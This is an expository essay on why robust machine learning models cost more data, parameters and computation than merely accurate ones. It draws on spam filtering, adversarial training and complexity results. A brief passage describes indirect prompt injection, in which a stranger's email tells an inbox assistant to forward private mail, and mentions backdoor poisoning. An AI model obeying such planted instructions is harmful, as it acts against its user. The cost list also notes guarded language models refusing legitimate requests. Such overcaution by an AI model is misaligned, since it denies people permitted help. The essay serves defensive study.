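# Why deploying a weak machine learning model is easy and securing a robust one is hard

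## What it takes to deploy a working model and what an attacker adds

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. An engineer collects inputs labelled with the right answers instead of writing rules by hand, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its outputs match those answers. Models built this way sort mail, screen card payments, recognise faces and, in the form of large language models, write text and operate other software. Engineers usually judge a model by how often it is right on inputs that resemble its training examples.

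Some people have a reason to attack a model. Spammers want their mail delivered, fraudsters want their payments approved, and a competitor may want a copy of a model that was expensive to build. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. In this field, a model is robust if it keeps giving right answers while an attacker tries to make it give wrong ones. Making a model robust usually takes more resources than making it accurate under ordinary conditions, though how much more depends on what the attacker can do and which resources are counted.

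### An ordinary deployment

An e-mail provider can build a spam filter by a standard procedure. In an illustrative case, its engineers gather 100,000 messages that users have already marked as spam or legitimate and set 10,000 aside for testing. They train a model on the rest, or they skip the training and rent a general language model, which they give a short instruction to sort mail. Either way, they then run the 10,000 held-out messages through the model and count the mistakes. If it gets 9,900 right, its standard accuracy, the share of ordinary, unmanipulated inputs that it handles correctly, is 99%. Finally, they put the model behind an interface through which the mail server submits each incoming message and receives a score. Messages that score above a threshold go to the junk folder.

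Little of this is hard. Users supply the labels for free, and the engineers can use the held-out score to decide when to stop. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes how a deployed system generally applies its model to real-world input that is "hopefully similar to the training data". The whole procedure depends on that similarity. This is a reasonable assumption for mail from people who aren't trying to evade the filter, since next month's newsletters and invoices will look much like last month's. But a spammer can check which messages arrived and change the next batch.

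### Standard risk and robust risk

Two formulas capture the difference, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set them out together. The standard risk of a model is its average loss over typical inputs:

$$R_{\text{standard}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(m_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input (a message) and $y$ is its right label (spam or legitimate). $D$ is the distribution of messages the provider ordinarily receives, with each kind weighted by how common it is. $m_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, so $m_\theta(x)$ is its verdict on $x$. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad that verdict is, in the simplest case 0 for right and 1 for wrong. $\mathbb{E}$ with its subscript means the average over messages drawn from $D$. With the 0-or-1 loss, standard risk is the error rate.

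The robust risk averages the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

$$R_{\text{robust}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

The set $N(x)$ contains every version of $x$ that the attacker can produce, and $x'$ is one such version. For each message, the $\max$ selects the version with the highest loss. The contents of $N(x)$ depend on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In research on images, $N(x)$ is usually every image whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a small amount. For spam, it might be every rewording that still advertises the same product. For a legitimate message, it contains only the message itself, because the spammer cannot edit other people's mail. With the 0-or-1 loss, one minus the robust risk is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still handles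 correctly when an attacker may alter them within the stated limits.

The two risks can differ widely. If 5,000 of the 10,000 held-out messages are spam, and the filter misclassifies 50 of these and 50 legitimate messages, its standard risk is 1%. If 3,000 of the spam messages, including the 50 it already misses, have at least one permitted rewording that gets through, adding the 50 misclassified legitimate messages gives a robust risk of 3,050 out of 10,000, or 30.5%.

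### What a test set can settle

Standard risk is a plain average, so a random sample estimates it well. With $n$ test messages and an error rate $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 10,000 messages and an error rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about 0.2 points. The provider can then say that its filter errs on between 0.8% and 1.2% of ordinary mail.

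Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose that one message in a million contains something worse than an ordinary mistake, such as a phrase that gets any text past the filter. The chance that a random test of $n$ messages includes at least one such message is $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$. For 10,000 messages it is about 1%, so the engineers will almost certainly find none. An attacker who makes three million random tries has about a 95% chance of finding one, and spammers already send mail in bulk.

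The engineers could run three million tests themselves and, if the model passed them all, be 95% confident that its failure rate was below one in a million. In general, ruling out a failure rate of $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker for whom a single crash outweighs 100 million faultless miles, and who would therefore have to test-drive at least that far. The mail provider would also have to establish the right label for each of the three million test messages, whereas a spammer already knows that the message is spam and only needs to see whether it arrived. Even if the model passed every test, the result would cover only messages drawn from $D$, and the spammer can send messages from a different distribution.

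An attacker does not have to search at random, either. In the same work, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stand. In the median case, the robot fell about once in 110,000 trials from random starting positions. They then trained a second model on the falls of earlier, less reliable versions of the robot and used it to pick the starting positions most likely to lead to a fall. Across five robots, this guided search found a fall with a median of 3,100 times fewer trials than random testing. In simulated driving, it found a crash with 198 times fewer. The expected search time for the humanoid dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the second model. These simulated machines were very different from spam filters, and the researchers had training records that an outside attacker would lack. The method was also meant for defenders, who can use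 it to find and fix failures before release, though it cannot show that no failures remain.

A defender must rule out every failure, because an attacker needs only one. Goodfellow and Papernot argued in a 2017 cleverhans blog post, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, that defence is hard because it requires good outputs "for every possible input", while models in ordinary use encounter only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Later that year, they restated the problem in terms of bounds in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. A test that finds $n$ failures shows that there are at least $n$, but security requires confidence that there are at most $n$, which takes a proof. The proofs available to them covered only small neighbourhoods around particular inputs.

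Defenders can only partly measure a model's robustness by attacking it themselves. An attack supplies some altered message, which may not be the worst one, so the loss it causes is at most the true maximum. Therefore, while a test set gives an unbiased estimate of the standard risk, a test with any particular attack tends to understate the robust risk, as Uesato and colleagues show in their work on adversarial risk. The gap can be very large. One defence for image classifiers kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, but fell to 0% when Uesato and colleagues searched harder for damaging inputs.

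The asymmetry has limits, though. A single success is of little use to a spammer unless the same trick works on thousands of other messages, and each trick stops working sooner if the provider retrains its filter. Attackers also don't have the advantage in every area of computing. Goodfellow and Papernot point to cryptography, where under reasonable assumptions a defender can reliably send a message that only the intended recipient can decrypt. Machine learning has no comparable guarantee so far. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that widely used algorithms lack such security proofs and that engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

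### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

Rewording spam to get it past a finished filter is an example of evasion, which means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong. Spam filters were among the earliest targets, and Vassilev and colleagues date the first demonstrations against them to 2004. Researchers later found the same weakness in neural networks that classify images, where the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In one example from Lohn, a common classifier labelled a photograph of a Georgetown University building a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn altered the photograph slightly, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

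Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In 2008, researchers showed that adding spam full of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training set could make the filter mark legitimate messages as spam. A filter that learns from users' clicks on "mark as spam" is exposed to this attack because spammers can open accounts too. Other attackers poison the data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answer only when it appears in an input.

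In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times. The copy may be valuable in itself, but Lohn thinks the greater danger is that it makes the other attacks easier, because the attacker can study it for weaknesses at leisure.

Language models have added two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, to make it act against its user. If the mail provider adds an assistant that summarises the inbox, a stranger's message might contain an instruction to forward private mail elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues call this variety "indirect" prompt injection and attribute the weakness to the models' lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

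How hard an attack is depends a good deal on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker knows all of the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and many real cases fall between the two. Few outsiders get white-box access, but researchers test with it because it shows how a defence fares against the best-informed opponent. Black-box access is often enough. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. However, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. That lower rate is a real handicap for an attacker with only one chance, but it is enough for a spammer who can keep trying.

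### Where the extra effort goes

A provider that wants its filter to hold up against spammers who study it faces costs of several kinds:

- Data. The engineers may need more labelled messages, and they have to check where the messages came from, since an attacker could have planted any of them.
- Computation. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated during training, adds a search for attacks to the ordinary work of training.
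- Lost accuracy or usefulness. A hardened filter tends to make more mistakes on ordinary mail, and a heavily guarded language model refuses some legitimate requests. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent.
- Access control. Someone has to set and enforce the rules that decide who or what may query, change or copy the model, and what the model itself may reach.
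- Testing. Held-out messages no longer suffice. People who know the defence have to try to break it, which is skilled work and easy to do badly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found that few defences had withstood attackers who adapted to them, and they blamed much of this on the difficulty of the evaluations.
- Upkeep. Spammers change their methods, so the retraining and the testing recur. Lohn adds that engineers often cannot patch a weakness in a model the way they would patch a bug in ordinary software.

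Hardening a model takes extra computation once per training run, but it also lowers accuracy on every ordinary message, whether or not anyone is attacking. Raff and colleagues therefore count the lost accuracy as a running cost. Some security measures can also reduce the need for others. For example, tight control over who may query a model can reduce the need to harden the model itself.

### A robust model and a secure system

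Raff and colleagues base their argument on that last possibility. They distinguish the robustness of a model from the security of the system around it, which includes how an organisation maintains, checks and deploys the model. Several of their recommendations don't change the model. Cryptographic signatures on labelled data expose later tampering. Requiring a payment card at sign-up makes queries riskier for an attacker. Hand-written rules can catch some of what the model misses. Auditing a random sample of the model's decisions gives a probable upper limit on how common attacks are.

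Other parts of the system may also limit the damage when the model is wrong. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera model mistakes a doctored stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The car may still stop if its radar detects crossing traffic or a fixed rule forbids it to cross a blind junction at speed. Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise treating a language model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a hijacked output can do little harm.

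A real case involving a mail filter partly supports this view. Researchers used metadata that the security company Proofpoint's product placed in e-mails to build a copy of its model, and the copy helped them get past the original. Raff and colleagues judge that the system as a whole remained functional and at low risk because it had several other parts that the researchers had not attacked. They cite the company's own response for this, and the case would be stronger evidence if those parts had been attacked and had held.

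E-mail providers also can't use one of the simplest protections, restricting who can query the model. A bank can limit its fraud model to registered customers, but a mail provider has to accept messages from strangers, and every message is in effect a query to the spam filter. A spammer only needs an account with the provider to see whether the filter blocked the message.

System design helps least when the attacker has a copy of the product. The antivirus company Cylance sold its malware detector to home users, so anyone could take it apart, learn what made it classify a file as harmless, and disguise malicious files accordingly. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, but they concluded that robust machine learning was one of the few viable remedies for Cylance.

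## Mathematical results on the data, size and computation robustness needs

Since 2018, theorists have tried to prove how many more training examples, how much larger a model and how much more computation a robust classifier needs. They study idealised data because nobody can write down the distribution of real e-mail or photographs. For some kinds of data, they can prove that robust learning is harder than standard learning whatever the training method. No experiment could establish this. But a company can't use the theorems to work out how much harder its own problem is, because that depends on unknown constants and unmeasured features of the data.

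### Training examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The average member of class $+1$ is an unknown list $\theta^*$ whose entries are around 1 in size, and the average member of class $-1$ is $-\theta^*$. An actual input adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate:

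$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ may be as high as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A 32×32 colour image has three numbers per pixel, so $d=3{,}072$ and $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4. When the noise is several times larger than the signal, thousands of coordinates together are still enough to identify the class almost perfectly, although each one alone carries almost no information about it.

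One labelled example can be enough for high standard accuracy here. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a list of weights, $w = yx$, and classifies each new input by the sign of the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 99%.

They then let an attacker change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. If the learner averages $yx$ over $n$ examples, it gets better weights, and it reaches 99% robust accuracy once

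$$n \ge C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for some constant $C$ and any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4. (Below about $d^{-1/4}/4$, the attacker is so weak that one example still suffices.) In the other direction, they proved that no learning algorithm can do noticeably better than a coin toss against this attacker if the noise is at its limit, the learner starts with no information about $\theta^*$, and

$$n \le C'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

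Robustness needs more data because an attacker can make small errors in the weights add up. The weights from a single example are mostly noise. On an ordinary input, this noise is unrelated to the noise in the input, so the products largely cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every coordinate in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With weights of size roughly $\sigma$, the drop is about $\varepsilon d\sigma$, while the score is only about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attack stops working when $n$ is somewhat larger than $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

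For 32×32 colour images, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, and for 224×224 ones it is about 388. These figures overstate the gap because the theorem multiplies them by $\varepsilon^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/4. (An $\varepsilon$ of 1 would let the attacker erase the difference between the class averages.) At $\varepsilon=1/4$, the product $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is 3.5 for the small images and 24 for the large ones. The number of examples needed also depends on the constants. Suppose that every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1, and that the noise is just low enough for one example to give 99% standard accuracy. With $d=3{,}072$, the one-example classifier then has a robust accuracy of about 50%, and averaging five examples raises it to 99%. With the dimensions of the larger images, reaching 99% takes about 14 examples.

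The impossibility proof uses the learner's uncertainty about $\theta^*$. After $n$ noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta^*$ has small entries. If none of them exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$. The training examples then provide no way to tell the two classes apart, so any classifier is right half the time on average. More computing power would not help, and the attacker doesn't need to tailor the change to the classifier.

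This is a strong result about how the requirement grows with $d$, but it implies little at the size of ordinary images. At $\varepsilon=1/4$, the expression $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ is about 0.4 for the small images and 2 for the large ones, leaving out the constant. Schmidt and colleagues also note that the bound might not hold for real data, because photographs may be much less noisy than the model's data, or because a network's design may contain useful information about images before training starts. The result is even less applicable to a spam filter, since rewording a message is nothing like adding a small number to each coordinate.

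They also gave a counterexample. In their Bernoulli model, every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the class pattern only slightly more often than not, say 63% of the time. One example again suffices for 99% standard accuracy, and a linear classifier, which adds up weighted coordinates, again needs many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough for 99% robust accuracy too. The two data models are equally easy for standard learning, so a company can't infer how much data robustness will need from how easily its classifier reached a good standard accuracy.

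In tests on real images, adding the rounding step cut the number of examples that robust training needed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness and likewise concluded that models that are both accurate and robust need more examples than models that are only accurate. They added that most of the proofs use simple synthetic distributions, with assumptions that real datasets don't meet.

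### Examples without labels

The additional examples may not need labels, which are often the expensive part of a dataset. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the Gaussian model and used a method called self-training. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for a large unlabelled set, and then trains the final classifier on those guesses. Some guesses are wrong, but enough are right for the errors to average out.

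In their version of the model, $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for a standard accuracy of at least two-thirds. With labelled data alone, a robust accuracy of 99.9% takes $4\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many. With self-training, $n_0$ labelled examples suffice if the learner also has $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many unlabelled ones. If $n_0$ is ten, the number of dimensions $d$ is ten million and $\varepsilon=1/4$, the learner needs either 2,500 labelled examples, or ten labelled and 180,000 unlabelled ones. The second option uses 72 times as much data, but a mail provider would probably prefer it because unlabelled messages cost almost nothing to collect.

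Unlabelled data is less useful when some of it is irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues found that if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples come from the two classes and the rest are noise, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. When half the unlabelled examples are irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples and so four times as many in total.

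Two other papers from the same spring reached similar results in the same model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that learning a robust classifier from unlabelled data takes as many examples as learning from labelled data, up to constant factors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reduces the labels to one. Its method uses unlabelled examples to find the line through the two class averages, and the single label to identify which end belongs to which class. This depends heavily on the data forming two neat clusters. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* that, for any data distribution, a learner with as much unlabelled data as the fully labelled method would need can use far fewer labels. In some problems the saving is arbitrarily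 large. Robustness may therefore require much more data without requiring many more human labels.

### Model size

A robust model may also have to be larger. To fit $n$ training examples, a model generally needs about $n$ adjustable parameters, just as solving $n$ equations takes $n$ unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the data.

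They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in the input that caused it. If a filter's score for a message is 0.5 above the threshold and its Lipschitz constant is $L$, an attacker must move the input by at least $0.5/L$ to get it past the filter. A small $L$ thus guarantees some robustness. For a model $f$ with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples closely, they showed that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

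$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof compares the chance that one smooth function fits the data with the number of functions a model can represent. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, so it is unlikely to match labels that contain randomness. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches $n$ such labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting. Rearranging this gives the formula above.

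Ignoring constant factors, a model with 60,000 parameters can fit 60,000 training images of 100 dimensions each, but its Lipschitz constant is at least 10. This lower limit falls to about 3.2 with 600,000 parameters and to 1 with six million. Halving the limit takes four times as many parameters.

The result holds under three conditions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
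- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all of them. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, although a mixture may not have the property itself.
- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise would allow an ideal predictor to. An engineer who stops training early can avoid this condition and with it the conclusion.

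It is also hard to choose $d$. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but most arrangements of 784 pixels look nothing like a digit, and the images vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using this smaller "effective dimension" as $d$. If it is between 15 and 150, the law gives a requirement of roughly one to ten million parameters for the 60,000 MNIST images. In earlier experiments, networks became robust at between 200,000 and three million parameters, so the prediction is about the right size, though Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

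"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" offers a guess that the effective dimension of ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs, is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each image. That implies a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the networks that researchers were training robustly had 0.1 to 1 billion. The lack of robust ImageNet models may therefore have been due only to network size. But the paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size existing networks had already reached. The law doesn't settle whether size was the obstacle until someone can measure the right dimension.

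The factor $d$ is also less universal than the law's name suggests. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a version for arbitrary data, in which the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is only about $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) keeps isoperimetry but extends the law from models with smoothly varying outputs to classifiers, whose output jumps from one label to another. It replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. A classifier that fits its training data and keeps this distance large again needs on the order of $nd$ parameters. This average is a weaker guide to security than the Lipschitz constant, because an attacker can look for the inputs closest to the boundary between labels.

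These are all minimum sizes. A model with $nd$ parameters is large enough to be robust, but the law does not guarantee that training will make it robust.

### Computation during training

Finding it may be the hardest part. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
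- Identifying one takes too much training data.
- A modest amount of data contains enough information, but extracting it takes too much computation.
- Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

There is an argument that a shortage of data is not what makes robust learning hard. If a robust classifier exists among a known set of candidates, a learner can test every candidate on the training examples under attack and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles it. Testing every candidate may still take too much computation, because the list may be exponentially long.

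They then constructed a problem for which that computation seems unavoidable. The inputs look like plain Gaussian noise, except in a few hidden directions in which the two classes are far apart. One additional coordinate reveals the label. Ordinary training quickly finds this coordinate and reaches high standard accuracy, but an attacker can overwrite it with a small change. A robust classifier has to use the hidden directions. The training examples contain enough information to identify them, but they proved that a broad class of algorithms would need a number of steps exponential in $d$ to do so.

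This class consists of algorithms that learn from statistical averages over the data rather than from individual examples. It includes logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. For these algorithms, the result needs no unproved assumption. Other algorithms might in principle do better, but Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, largely ruled this out with a construction from cryptography. The task is to distinguish truly random strings from strings produced by a generator built on the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can do this even after very large changes to the inputs. Without them, no efficient algorithm can learn to do it robustly, provided that the quadratic residuosity problem is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

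Such problems show that robust learning can be exponentially harder than standard learning. But the robust signal in these problems is hidden by design, and nobody has shown that it is hidden in the same way in photographs or e-mails. Computational hardness can also work against the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes classification problems in which damaging changes to the input exist but an attacker with limited computing power has little chance of finding them.

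### Checking a finished model

A defender may want proof that a trained model is robust. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit's sum changes sign, the whole network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of signs, and a verifier that splits the problem unit by unit has to examine all of them in the worst case.

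*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm that a given input violates a property, but no known algorithm can always decide in reasonable time whether such an input exists. An efficient algorithm would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer and one output.

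Katz and colleagues verified real networks despite the worst-case hardness. Their program, also called Reluplex, splits the problem on a unit only when it has to, and it could ignore many units altogether. They used it on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations. They proved, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Properties like this one are easy to state as inequalities on distances and speeds, but a mail provider would first have to define mathematically which rewordings still advertise the same product.

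Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that slightly changing a network's weights at random does not, in general, make hard verification problems easy, so the hard cases don't all depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The proof translates logical formulas called 3-SAT formulas into networks, using four ReLUs per clause, so that the network's highest possible output reveals how many clauses can be true at once. Small random changes to all the weights leave the correct verdict unchanged with a probability of more than 99.9%. Verification therefore stays hard in the worst case, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

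A network with few inputs can be verified by enumerating its linear pieces. With one hidden layer of $n$ units and $d$ inputs, this takes around $n^d$ steps, which for 100 units is $10^{10}$ with five inputs and $10^{20}$ with ten. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, concluded that no algorithm could do substantially better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recounts that an algorithm OpenAI released on October 26, 2026, and another from Anthropic later that month, refuted it. The 2025 argument therefore no longer rules out a substantially faster algorithm.

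Nobody has found a correspondingly faster way to verify neural networks, but the proof that none exists relied on a hypothesis that has been refuted. Molter describes a replacement hypothesis about finding groups of mutually connected points in a graph. It would restore the lost bound for that problem and should also restore the one for verification, because Froese and colleagues' proof starts from the same problem. Their other hardness results, and those of Katz and colleagues, do not depend on the refuted hypothesis.

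The new algorithms are also only slightly faster than exponential. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an older and weaker assumption instead, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT with $n$ variables still can't be solved in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps. Together with Soltanalian's compact translation, this hypothesis implies that exact verification of a network with $s$ units takes more than about $2^{s^{0.99}}$ steps in the worst case.

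### Accuracy and robustness

More data, parameters and computation would not help if robustness and accuracy were incompatible. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off inherent, and the best-known argument for this view is *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues. In their model, each input has one strong feature, a number that is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. It also has many weak features, each mostly noise with a tiny average shift $\eta$ towards the correct label. A classifier that averages the weak features can be more than 99% accurate. But an attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse all these shifts at once while barely changing the strong feature.

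They proved that a classifier with standard accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=95\%$, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% has at most 1.9%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. A very accurate classifier must follow the weak features whenever they disagree with the strong one, since that is the only way to be right in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. The attacker creates the same disagreement in the other 95%. Unlimited training data would not change this result, whereas in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough data yields a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

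Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from the training methods, not the data. They measured the distance between the closest images from different classes in several standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the closest pair differed by about 0.21 in at least one value, while researchers usually allow an attacker to change each value by at most 0.031. If images of different classes are always more than twice that far apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust.

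Both theorems are correct, and the disagreement is about which assumption fits real data. For small changes to the pixels of photographs, Yang and colleagues' assumption is better supported, because they measured actual images while Tsipras and colleagues assumed a distribution. People's ability to recognise slightly altered pictures also supports it. But building the ideal classifier requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, and a dataset contains only a sample of them. A robust and accurate classifier may therefore exist even when there is too little data or computation to find it.

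The answer also depends on the threat model, since a stronger attacker can close the distance between classes. A fraudster can copy a bank's genuine notice word for word and change only the link. A filter that checks only the wording then receives identical text from both senders, so it must either deliver both messages or block both.

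## Experiments on the cost of training robust models

The theorems don't establish what it takes to make a model robust in practice. Researchers have measured this by training robust models, most often on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as horse and truck. Newer experiments with language models also measure the resources an attacker needs.

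### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training tries to minimise the robust risk directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a minimum over the model's parameters of a maximum over the permitted changes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

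The inner maximum is the attack, as in the robust risk, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.031 (8/255) per pixel value, which is a change of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a method called projected gradient descent. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse. One training update works like this:

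1. Pick a random starting point within the permitted range around the image.
2. Run the model forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ attack steps.
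6. Update the model's parameters on the altered image, using its original label.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each attack step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{N(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell(m_\theta(x^t),\,y)\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. To check that these steps came close to the maximum loss, they attacked individual test images from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. A rare and much worse alteration could still exist, but an attacker who follows gradients would have trouble finding it.

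Adversarial training had a large effect. After ordinary training, the wider network had a standard accuracy of 95.2%, but a 20-step attack cut this to 3.5%. After adversarial training, it had a standard accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Network size also mattered, as Bubeck and Sellke's later law would suggest. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images of handwritten digits learned nothing when trained on attacked ones, and gave the same answer for every image.

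### What the attack steps cost

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each attack step adds another pair, so training with $K$ steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation. The factor is 8 for the seven steps on CIFAR-10 and 41 for the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on handwritten digits.

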